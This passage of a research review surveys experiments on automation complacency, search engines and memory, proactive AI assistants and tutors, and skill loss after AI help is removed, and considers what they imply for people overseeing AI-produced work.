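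Endsley and Kaber reported a more complicated pattern in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people did a control task with different parts of it automated. They recovered less well from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions. But their awareness was higher when the machine had been choosing between options, the opposite of what the 1995 experiment would suggest.

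A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage, or went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and used Kendall's tau to calculate how closely the rankings matched. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

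More automation went with better routine performance (an average tau of 0.51) but worse performance when people had to take over from a failed system (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29). The pattern was much stronger in experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose an action. In those experiments, the tau for taking over was −0.90, although it seems to come from only two experiments. By this distinction, an AI agent that picks a hotel chooses an action, but a briefing that lists hotels does not.

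Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in realistic simulators, doubt that these results apply to professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four show little sign of the trade-off. Only one of the four measured how well people took over after a failure. It tested air traffic controllers and found that the degree of automation had no effect. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators did no better or worse at routine work with more automation, and their situation awareness rose.

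These studies are too few to show that professionals are immune, especially since only one of them tested a takeover. The objection is also weaker for everyday uses of AI, because someone who switches on an AI agent at home doesn't have a nuclear operator's years of training on one plant, and may have had less preparation than the students did.

### When checking less is sensible

Drivers of partially automated cars have to watch the road and be ready to take over while the car steers and controls its own speed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on in some studies, but not in others. Some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found a level similar to manual driving. Even a clear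 increase in glances away would not prove that drivers had become complacent, because a car that steers itself well may need less watching.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the whole idea of complacency. They argued that people cannot look at everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events. Calling this complacency would "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. In their view, people are complacent only if they check less often than the best possible strategy requires.

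The numbers in Skitka's experiment partly support this objection. A gauge stayed in the red for no more than ten seconds, so a person had to look about 400 times over the eight flights to be sure of catching every gauge event. Those looks would catch 78 events without the aid, but only four unannounced events with it. Leaving aside the aid's wrong instructions, each look would therefore find about a twentieth as much for the same effort.

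However, the aided group steered no better than the unaided group and found the experiment just as difficult, even though they checked less. The unaided group caught nearly all of the unannounced events while steering about as well, so frequent checking was manageable for an hour. The aided group may still have chosen sensibly if they cared little about missing a few events, which had no consequences for them in a laboratory. The experiment did not measure how much they cared.

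To test complacency fairly, a researcher has to record how often people check, for instance by tracking their eyes, and work out how often they should check, given how often the aid fails, how serious a missed event is and what other work suffers while they look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes this approach for a flight simulation with one automated task, assigning a penalty to the way each person divides their attention. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the contract calculation, where the manager could sensibly stop asking once the assistant was good enough. In data from an earlier experiment, the model assigned higher penalties to people with constant, highly reliable automation.

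If one strategy is best for everyone, groups that monitor differently cannot all be using it. This supports the idea that reliable automation can lead people away from the best strategy, at least in that simulation. But the conclusion depends on the penalties set in the model. A researcher studying AI oversight would have to justify similar penalties for missing a clause or reopening a document, not just count how rarely people open the original agreement.

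### Known gauges and questions nobody has posed

The flight simulations were in some ways more demanding than reading a contract. A gauge event disappeared after ten seconds, while a termination clause stays on the page. The manager needs to look only once, at any time before signing, so the impracticality of constant checking is a weaker excuse. The manager also has no moving target to track, although a busy inbox can compete for attention in much the same way.

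But finding what the aid had left out was easier for participants in the simulations than for the manager. The researchers showed them every gauge, taught them what counted as an event and let them practise the response. Participants already knew to ask whether a needle was in the red, and the experiments measured whether they kept checking. They didn't have to work out that a fifth gauge ought to exist, whereas the manager had to do something similar to think of the exit terms.

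The results therefore apply best to overseers who work from a checklist. Suppose the manager's firm requires every buyer to check price, data rules and termination before signing. The simulations suggest that a manager who has read many good summaries may stop opening the agreement to check termination, even though it is on the list. They don't show whether a manager without a list would become less likely to think of termination. Skitka's team also didn't retest both groups without the aid, so the experiment doesn't show whether people had lost any ability.

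## Experiments on search engines and memory

A search engine responds only to queries, so it is a looser parallel to a daily briefing than the aids in the flight simulations, which announced events unprompted. But psychologists have studied for about fifteen years how easy access to answers affects what people remember and how much they think they know, and people worried about AI assistants often draw on their results.

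Looking something up instead of memorising it is a form of cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work such as remembering or reasoning. Shopping lists and calculators are older examples. Offloading is often sensible, since a written list is more reliable than most people's memory. People also offload onto each other, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. For example, one partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of bills, so each only needs to know when to ask the other.

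### Saved and erased statements

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner tested whether people treat computers in the same way. Their 2011 paper, *Google Effects on Memory*, reports four experiments. In the second, 60 students read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. The researchers told half the students that the computer would save what they typed, and told the other half that the computer would erase it. They also asked half of each group to try to remember the statements.

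Students later recalled about 30% of the statements they had typed when they expected the computer to erase them, and about 20% when they expected it to save them. Asking students to remember the statements made no significant difference. The gap was smaller in the third experiment, where students only had to recognise the statements. They scored 93% for erased statements and between 85% and 88% for saved ones.

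In the fourth experiment, the computer saved every statement in one of six folders with names like FACTS and INFO. Students recalled only 23% of the statements but named the right folder for 49%. These figures are hard to compare because students were reminded of each statement's topic when asked for its folder, but had no reminder when asked to recall the statements. Anyone who remembered the six folder names would also guess the right one about one time in six.

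The Psychologist noted that the study did not involve the internet, and that people might have remembered just as little if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. The students also took the memory test without the saved files, which they could normally open. Likewise, the manager in the contract case can forget what clause 31 contains and look it up later if the agreement is still in the inbox. But the manager has to know that there is something to look up, and the students knew this because they had typed every statement themselves.

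### The experiment that failed to replicate

Sparrow's first experiment is the most relevant to asking questions, because it tested whether people think of the internet when they don't know something. Students answered a set of easy or hard trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to indicate the colour. If a word is already on someone's mind, its meaning distracts them and they take longer to respond. The students responded more slowly to computer-related words such as "Google" than to other words, especially after hard questions. The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of looking it up.

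In 2018, a project to repeat 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* retested this one. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, compared response times to the two kinds of word after hard questions. The effect size, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37 in the original and 0.05 among the 234 people in the replication. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.45), although the replication had about an 81% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Seven other experiments in the project also failed to replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

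Sparrow's team did not reply to requests for materials before the replication, but afterwards pointed out differences in the design. For example, students in the original study had to hold a new six-digit number in mind for every word, whereas people in the replication kept the same number throughout. Camerer and colleagues thought this was an implausible explanation for the result, but could not rule it out.

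Guido Hesselmann then repeated the experiment in Germany with these corrections and more up-to-date words. In Hesselmann (2020), *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, the 89 people in the main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words after hard questions, and 825 to other words. The data were about five times more likely if hard questions had no special effect on computer words than if they did. The result was similar among the 57 people who said they would normally look up a hard question online. Hesselmann also found that an important result in the original paper came from four words, "Google", "Yahoo", "Target" and "Nike", and that Sparrow's team had not explained why they chose them. A further replication, Shaw (2022), *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, also found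 no evidence of the effect.

These failures do not show that the saved-and-erased results were wrong. The replication project's rule was to retest each paper's first experiment with a significant result, so it did not test the other three. This is easy to miss because FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one replication of the 2011 paper and marks it as failed.

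The saved-and-erased effect has held up better, under the condition stated in the title of Schooler and Storm's 2021 paper, *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well Than Deleted Information, If the Saving Process Is Perceived as Reliable*. This condition makes the effect look more like a reasonable decision than a failing, since people stop memorising things when they have reason to trust the computer.

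### A meta-analysis of very different studies

Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, totaling 30,889 participants. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The overall effect was moderate and statistically significant, but individual results ranged from −0.85, an effect in the opposite direction, to 4.38, which is extremely large for psychology.

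The meta-analysis adds little to the individual experiments. Its studies differ too much for the average to mean much, and they include one on smartphone memory training for older adults and another on reading from screens and paper, neither of which is about search engines replacing memory. Gong and Yang conclude that the effect is stronger on phones and weaker in people who know more, but none of the tests they report for differences between studies covers either factor.

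One of its subgroups covers people's confidence in their own intelligence and memory rather than how much they remember. The average effect was large (0.91) but uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 1.59). Misjudging what one knows is a different problem from remembering less, because people can look up a fact they know they have forgotten but have no reason to look up one they wrongly believe they know.

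### Mistaking online knowledge for one's own

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil studied this second problem in nine experiments published in 2015. Typically, they asked people to explain everyday things, such as how a zip works. One group searched the internet to check their explanations, and the other did not. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, without looking anything up. The searchers rated themselves higher, even in a version where they had searched and not found the answer.

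In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated the basic result in four experiments. People who searched for explanations were more confident in their ability to explain things than people who read the same explanations without searching. In another experiment, 166 people overestimated themselves significantly more with the internet than without it, but judged themselves more accurately when they had an explicit standard for comparison.

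*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with a total of 1,917 participants. In some, people took a general knowledge quiz with or without Google. According to the New Statesman (2022), those who used Google were more likely to agree with statements such as "I am smart" and to overestimate how well they would do in a quiz without Google.

Part of that difference may come from the group without Google. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports two experiments in which a hard quiz led people to lower their estimates of their own knowledge, intelligence and memory. People who have just struggled through a quiz unaided also have a better idea of what score to expect next time. This objection is weaker against Eliseev and Marsh, whose comparison group read the explanations and did not take a quiz.

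It also cannot explain another of Ward's results. People answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia, then saw those questions again mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports that Google users were less accurate and more likely to credit their own memory with answers they had found online. Ward thinks Google is so quick that people forget they used it.

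If speed is the cause, people may be even more likely to mistake an answer for their own knowledge when it arrives without a search. But a briefing comes as a message from an assistant, which might remind them where the information came from. Ward's experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

### Whether one search leads to another

Search can also become a habit, even within one session. In a 2017 paper in the journal *Memory*, Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin had people answer hard trivia questions either with Google or from memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. Those who had started with Google were more likely to use it again and turned to it sooner. About 30% of them did not try to answer any of the easier questions from memory.

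People who rely on a search engine therefore make more queries, not fewer. Someone can rely just as much on a daily briefing without asking for anything. The experiment also doesn't show that people lost the ability to remember or to ask questions. They chose not to use their memory, which may have worked as well as before, and the researchers supplied all the questions.

Trying to answer before searching may help people learn. Giebl and colleagues (2021), in *Answer First or Google First?*, taught people some basic computer programming and then gave them a problem that required something they had not been taught. People who attempted the problem before looking it up later remembered more of the relevant information than people who searched straight away. Trying first may help because people notice what they don't know. An assistant that gives the answer first removes this occasion to try,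 although a person could still stop to think before reading the answer.

But searching is not always better for learning than receiving information. *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021) compared people who searched for information with people who read it on a screen. According to The Hechinger Report, the readers learned more, even though the searchers had found exactly the same information. The researchers give an explanation similar to Sparrow's, that people who see how easily they can find something again are less likely to memorise it.

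### From feeling informed to asking less

In Rutsch (2015), *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are*, Fisher argues that people do not realise how poor their explanations are until they run into the gaps, and that the internet spares them from having to face their "own ignorance and ask for help". If so, a person who feels informed will not notice a gap to ask about, as may have happened to the manager with the summary.

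An earlier experiment gives some support to the first part of this argument. In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (2008), people answered health questions before and after searching the web. Searching helped overall, changing 161 wrong answers to right ones and 47 right answers to wrong ones. But among people with wrong answers, the share who were confident or very confident rose from 55.3% before searching to 82.0% afterwards, so a smaller share had doubts that might have led them to check further.

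The second part, that confident people ask fewer questions, has much less support. Fisher's and Ward's experiments measured how people rated their knowledge, what scores they predicted and where they thought their answers had come from. The experiments did not measure how many questions people had about new material. Confidence could even increase questioning, because someone who feels knowledgeable about a subject may be more willing to challenge an expert. Learning a little about contracts can also let people ask about terms they had never heard of before.

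These results are also difficult to apply to anticipatory assistance. Search engine users have to form a query, although Fisher points out that Google often completes it and shows an answer without a click. In the experiments, the researchers had already done the harder part by choosing the questions, so a participant who typed "how does a zip work" did not have to notice that zips need explaining.

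The same limit applies to direct comparisons between search and chatbots. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people research purchases using either a traditional search engine or a search tool built on a language model. Those using the language model finished faster and made fewer but more complex queries. Their decisions were about as accurate when the model's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Making fewer queries does not necessarily mean they wanted to know less, since one long question can replace several short ones. Participants also still had to ask, so the experiment shows how people query a chatbot but not how they respond when it offers information unprompted.

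In these experiments, the comparison group that read the material without searching comes closest to people who get help without asking for it. These readers were less overconfident than the searchers in Eliseev and Marsh's experiments, and learned more than the searchers in those of Fisher and colleagues, which suggests that removing the search might do some good. But the researchers gave them a text that answered the question at hand, so they never had to notice that an answer was missing. Someone reading a summary of a supplier agreement might have to, because the summary also determines which questions get answered.

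## Experiments in which the assistant speaks first

In the search experiments, users started the interaction. More recent experiments compare an AI assistant that waits for a request with one that starts the conversation. Most lasted a single session, so they mainly provide evidence about whether people ask fewer questions, not whether they lose the ability to ask them.

### A mentor for a lesson on Bayes' theorem

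Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI Ask First?*, had 81 people teach themselves from a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Everyone could write to an AI mentor while watching. The researchers randomly assigned people either a reactive mentor, which helped only when asked, or a proactive one, which also sent short prompts of its own. They tested everyone's knowledge before and after the video.

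*Should AI Ask First?* (2026), the Technical University of Munich's summary of the experiment, describes when the mentor spoke first. It prompted learners at natural breaks, such as the start of a new chapter, and took their first test into account. If a learner paused or rewound, the mentor could offer related help later in the video. It did not prompt learners who had just been talking to it.

| | Proactive mentor | Reactive mentor |
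|---|---|---|
| Average messages exchanged per learner | 10.51 | 2.89 |
| Learners who never interacted with the mentor | 8.1% | 31.8% |
| Messages that were off topic | 2.0% | 6.8% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The percentages in the second row fit groups of 37 and 44 people, which would mean that 3 learners ignored the proactive mentor and 14 never used the reactive one.

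Those 14 people show that an assistant that waits for questions does not necessarily get them. Some of them may have understood the video, and others may not have known what to ask. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) argues that reactive assistants favour students who are already good at working out what to ask, because students have to set their own goals, say what they are unsure about and judge the AI's answers.

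Both groups knew more after the video than before. The reactive group gained more, but the difference was not significant. With 81 people and one short lesson, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The reactive group also reported more choice and control over their interactions with the mentor.

More conversation therefore did not clearly benefit these learners. Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, warn against treating engagement as success because a system can increase the time people spend with it without improving their learning or their control over what happens.

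### Whether the extra messages were questions

The proactive group exchanged more than three times as many messages, but this does not necessarily mean that participants asked more questions of their own, because a message can also be a reply to the mentor's question or a simple "yes, please".

The conversations suggest that many of the extra messages were replies. According to TUM, learners with the proactive mentor accepted more help and attempted more answers, which people tend to do when prompted. The researchers sorted learners by behavior, and the type who mainly accepts help occurred only in the proactive group. Learners with the reactive mentor more often asked isolated questions or requested a summary or a rewording. The proactive group discussed more topics, but the mentor may have raised many of them.

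TUM gives no separate count of the questions that learners thought of themselves, and the message totals don't show which group asked more of them. If all 2.89 messages in the reactive group were independent questions, the maximum possible, then the proactive group asked more only if such questions made up over 28% of its messages. A share above or below 28% seems possible with a mentor that sends a prompt at each new chapter.

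Another experiment did count requests for help separately. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026), 117 adults solved calculus problems on paper for 35 minutes with an AI tutor. In two of the three groups, a phone camera let the tutor see the page. One tutor looked at the page only when the learner sent a message. The other also checked the page at regular intervals and could comment unprompted.

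Learners with the reactive camera tutor asked for help an average of 13.6 times, and those with the proactive one asked 14.1 times. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many messages they wrote or in what they asked for, such as a check of their work or the next step. Unrequested help therefore did not noticeably replace people's own questions in this experiment. It may have done so for a few learners, since six of the 40 with the proactive tutor never asked for help, and five of those six received some anyway. But three of the 37 with the reactive camera tutor also never asked, so the difference could easily be chance.

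The two experiments' results probably differ because of what the assistants sent. Kotalwar and colleagues' tutor stayed silent after 96% of its checks of the page. It sent about four unrequested messages per learner, and nearly all of them pointed out an error, which a learner can correct without writing back. The mentor in the Bayes experiment sent prompts that drew people into conversation. A designer can therefore raise or lower the number of messages people send by rewording the prompts, whether or not anyone becomes more curious.

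The calculus tutor also gave help that few learners would have asked for. People in all three groups rarely asked it to find a mistake, presumably because they seldom knew they had made one. One learner who had missed an error was pleased that the tutor worked "without me having to ask a question". Of the 32 people who received unrequested messages, 11 said they wanted more of them. Another wanted the tutor to point out mistakes unprompted but not to suggest the next step.

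Scores rose from 3.3 to 4.6 out of nine across the whole experiment, with no significant difference between groups, but the study had a good chance of detecting only a gap of about 1.3 points or more. The test also measured calculus rather than error-spotting. A learner whose tutor catches every slip has less reason to practise checking, and the test would not have shown whether that skill suffered.

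### When unrequested help feels like criticism

People may also turn down unprompted help. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked American full-time workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In their first experiment, 761 people read one of four versions, in which either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor helped, either on request or unprompted. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

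People found unprompted help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from Taylor or ChatGPT. Based on the published averages, the gap was about 0.8 standard deviations for Taylor and 0.25 for ChatGPT. It was smaller for ChatGPT mainly because people found ChatGPT's help more threatening than Taylor's even when they had requested it.

The second experiment, with 571 people, used a fictional PowerPoint assistant. In one version it offered to help and asked whether to proceed, and in another it announced that it had already made a draft. People found both more threatening than help they had requested, with no significant difference between the two. Asking for permission may therefore do little to make unrequested help more welcome, although it still lets people refuse.

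In both experiments, people were less willing to accept unprompted help and less likely to expect to use the assistant again. Harari and Amir attribute this to the feeling of threat, and their statistical analysis links the two. But they measured that feeling rather than varying it directly, so a simpler reaction, such as annoyance at the interruption, might explain part of the result.

These were also reactions to an imagined assistant. The calculus learners who received unrequested help mostly agreed that it supported their progress and disagreed that it interrupted them. But they had signed up for a lesson with a tutor, while the office workers pictured software intervening in a job they were supposed to be good at. An experienced overseer is more like the office workers. If such a person dismisses unrequested help, they keep the habit of asking their own questions but may also dismiss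 a warning they needed.

### Programming assistants that interrupt

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 65 students work on Python tasks for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The proactive versions read the student's code and suggested fixes, explanations or new features when the student paused or the code failed to run. With them, the share of automated tests that students' programs passed rose by 11.6% to 18%.

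However, the ordinary assistant could not see the code. One student preferred the proactive assistant because "it had more context". The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from speaking first. Kotalwar and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the camera to both the reactive and proactive tutors.

Students also checked their own programs more. In the tasks where they built a small system, the instructions told them to write tests. Only 13.3% did so with the ordinary assistant, compared with 33.3% with the proactive versions. This is one of the few signs in these experiments that unrequested help can make people check more. But the assistant could suggest tests, so some students may have accepted them without considering what needed testing. If the assistant had missed a fault in the code, its tests might have missed it too.

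Several students valued being told things they "didn't know to ask for", but fewer preferred the proactive assistant when it made suggestions more often. Between 80% and 90% preferred it in the two versions that waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions. In the third version, which waited five seconds and offered more suggestions at a time, only 47% did, even though students' programs still passed more tests than with the ordinary assistant.

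*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at whether people knew what the AI was doing. Eighteen programmers each tried three versions of an assistant that could edit their code. One acted only on request. Another acted unprompted, without showing on screen where it was working. The third, called Codellaborator, also acted unprompted but showed its own cursor and could discuss particular lines of code in separate threads.

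| Average | On request only | Unprompted, not visible | Unprompted, visible (Codellaborator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the AI's actions (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |
| Seconds spent interpreting each AI response | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that proactive agents make programmers more efficient, but the time to finish a task did not differ significantly between versions. Programmers spent less time interpreting each response from the proactive agents, but the agent they could not see gave them about twice as many responses to interpret as the assistant that acted on request. Multiplying the time per response by the number of responses gives roughly 6.7 minutes of interpreting per person with the unseen agent, 5.6 with the on-request assistant and 5.4 with Codellaborator.

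The awareness ratings matter more for oversight. People felt they knew significantly less about what the AI was doing when it acted unprompted and out of sight. The visible cursor seems to have restored some of that awareness, and eight participants said it helped, but awareness ratings for the two proactive versions did not differ significantly. The ratings measure only how aware people felt, not whether they would have missed a bad edit.

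Half of the participants gradually shifted from writing code to reviewing the AI's. One of them noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". Others worried that they no longer understood the program well enough to maintain it. A reviewer who does not understand a program can still run it to see whether it works, but will struggle to think of the less obvious cases it should handle.

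These programmers also wrote to the two proactive versions of the AI more often (229 and 250 times) than to the version that acted on request (174 times). As in the Bayes experiment, these totals include replies to the AI, so they don't show that anyone asked more questions.

### Assistants that volunteer questions

An assistant that speaks first can ask a question instead of giving an answer. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared AI explanations that gave a reason with explanations framed as questions, and found that people judged the logic of arguments more accurately with the questions. Suppose someone argues that a supplier has many customers, so it must fix faults quickly. An AI could call the argument weak and say why, or it could leave the person to find the flaw by asking, "Does having many customers show that a supplier fixes faults quickly?"

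However, the question still directs the person to a particular argument. It may help them judge that argument without making them better at choosing which arguments to examine.

*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) had 270 secondary-school pupils consider, over a series of lessons, how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the problem with an AI that asked for evidence, raised objections and pointed out affected people the pupil had missed, but would not make the decision. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and help from a teacher, and a third had ordinary lessons.

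Pupils completed worksheets before and after, and were scored from 7 to 28 on skills such as defining the problem, comparing options and planning to monitor the results. The average gain was 5.99 points with the AI, 4.63 with the printed questions and 2.59 with ordinary lessons. Much of the AI group's improvement over ordinary lessons therefore came from the investigation itself. The AI's extra benefit was largest for planning, monitoring and considering other people's interests, where it could follow up on whatever a pupil had left out.

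This is encouraging, but the evidence has several weaknesses. Each class was entirely in one group, so a good teacher or a keen class could account for some of the difference. Pupils in the AI group also had a lesson on checking what an AI tells them, and those who checked its claims more often gained more, so the lesson may have helped as much as the AI's questions. None of the 1,890 pairs of before-and-after ratings showed a fall, which is unusual because small inconsistencies in marking would normally produce at least a few.

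The worksheet scores also did not cover the pupils' own questions. Pupils might have learned to ask who else a decision affects because the AI had asked it so often, or they might have learned only to answer well when prompted by a worksheet.

An AI assistant can also anticipate a person's mistake. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested an AI that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. Among 628 people, these explanations improved the ability to decide independently more than ordinary explanations did, without making decisions less accurate. Anticipation therefore need not weaken people's skills, and here the explanations were useful because the AI predicted people's reasoning. But the study compared them with another kind of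 AI explanation, so it does not show that people did better than they would have with no AI.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to hold back the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing functions make people think for themselves before relying on an AI, for example by having them make a decision before they see its recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared them with simpler designs that showed the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance.

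However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. Most of the benefit from the forcing functions went to people with a high need for cognition, psychologists' term for a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Overseers who dislike that kind of effort may gain the least from such a feature even though they need it most.

In the contract case, the assistant might ask the manager to list what matters in a supplier agreement before it shows the summary. A manager who wrote "how do we get out of it?" would notice that the summary didn't answer that question. But a manager who had never thought about leaving a contract would omit the question, and the summary would look complete.

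*To Trust or to Think* also concerns how well people detect wrong recommendations, which is a different task from noticing omissions. As with the training in the flight simulations, a feature that helps people reject bad advice may do little to help them notice omissions. For that, a forcing function would probably need to have people state what they expect to see, as well as what they would decide.

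Companies may also be reluctant to add such features. A user who has to write a list before reading each morning's briefing loses much of the briefing's convenience, and the loss would be even greater with an agent meant to finish work before anyone asks.

### Suggested questions and people's own

None of these experiments tested follow-up questions that the AI suggests and then answers. In the climate lessons, the AI asked the questions, but the pupil had to answer them.

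Chat logs offer some indirect evidence about how an AI's questions affect the questions people ask. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted a chatbot's questions into those that invite reflection, such as "What assumptions are you making?", and practical ones, such as "What format should I use?" They then matched similar conversations and compared what users wrote next.

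In three collections of conversations with AI, people wrote slightly more exploratory questions after the reflective kind than after the practical kind. The chance that they asked any question at all rose in one collection, fell in another and did not change significantly in the third. In the collection where it fell, a simple count of questions would have shown a decline even though people explored more.

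The differences were small, and the chatbots did not ask their questions at random. Someone already thinking hard may prompt the AI to ask a more reflective question and then keep thinking hard. Borah and colleagues matched conversations partly on how exploratory the user had been beforehand, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

An experiment would have to count the questions people type separately from the suggestions they tap to find out what suggested follow-ups do. Suppose a manager used to type four questions about each agreement, and now taps three suggestions and types one. The log shows four questions in both cases, though the manager now comes up with only one of them independently. Nothing is lost if the suggestions cover what the manager would have asked anyway, but the total would still be four if the manager had stopped asking about ending the contract and no suggestion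 mentioned it.

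## Experiments that take the AI away after people have used it

A manager who taps three suggested questions and types one may still be able to write all four, but nobody can tell while the suggestions are on screen. Taking the assistant away can show whether the manager has lost some of that ability or was just using it less.

The control group, which never has the assistant, should spend the same time on the same material. Because this group gets practice, it may score higher even if the assisted group has forgotten nothing. Such a gap still counts as lost ability. Testing both groups before the help starts can show whether the assisted group got worse or the control group got better. Ideally, the control group's screen also changes when the assisted group loses the assistant, since losing a tool halfway through a task may distract people for a while.

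Researchers have run tests like this on arithmetic, reading, programming and fact-checking, but not on how well people write questions.

### Scores after the assistant is gone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues report three removal experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had a chatbot beside the problems. The researchers had given it the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not affect their pay. Each experiment took about 15 minutes or less.

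| Final three problems | Correct, chatbot removed | Correct, never had it | Skipped, chatbot removed | Skipped, never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

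The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by asking it, even if they could not do fractions. This rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without help, and the researchers based exclusions on that test. They also gave the control group a panel of worked solutions, which they removed before the final problems. With these changes, the gap in correct answers fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The reading experiment also had an unaided pretest and found a gap of 13 points, though in a much smaller sample.

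For oversight, skipping problems may matter more than getting the arithmetic wrong. People can look up a rule they have forgotten, but if they give up at the first difficulty, they may never ask a question. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slow by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. However, participants' pay was fixed, so they lost no pay by skipping a fraction problem, and an overseer usually has more at stake.

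Programmers also did worse after using AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, but they were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work.

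The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Someone who supervises a coding agent needs similar debugging skills, so this result is more relevant to oversight than the one on fractions.

Changing the number of points deducted for help had a weaker effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two of three groups could use AI help, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each click on the help button revealed the position of one object and deducted 0.1 points for one randomly chosen group and 0.18 for the other.

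The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if cheap help replaced practice, but the difference between cheap help and none would not pass the usual test of significance. Final accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The clearest sign of harm is that people who had cheap help later took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had none. But those who had expensive help took only 87.

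In one experiment, students who had been allowed to use AI did better on a later test without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool and the others could use none. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later, it was still 3.9 points above the control group's 50.0%. The AI group had spent less of its time writing and more of it reading and searching.

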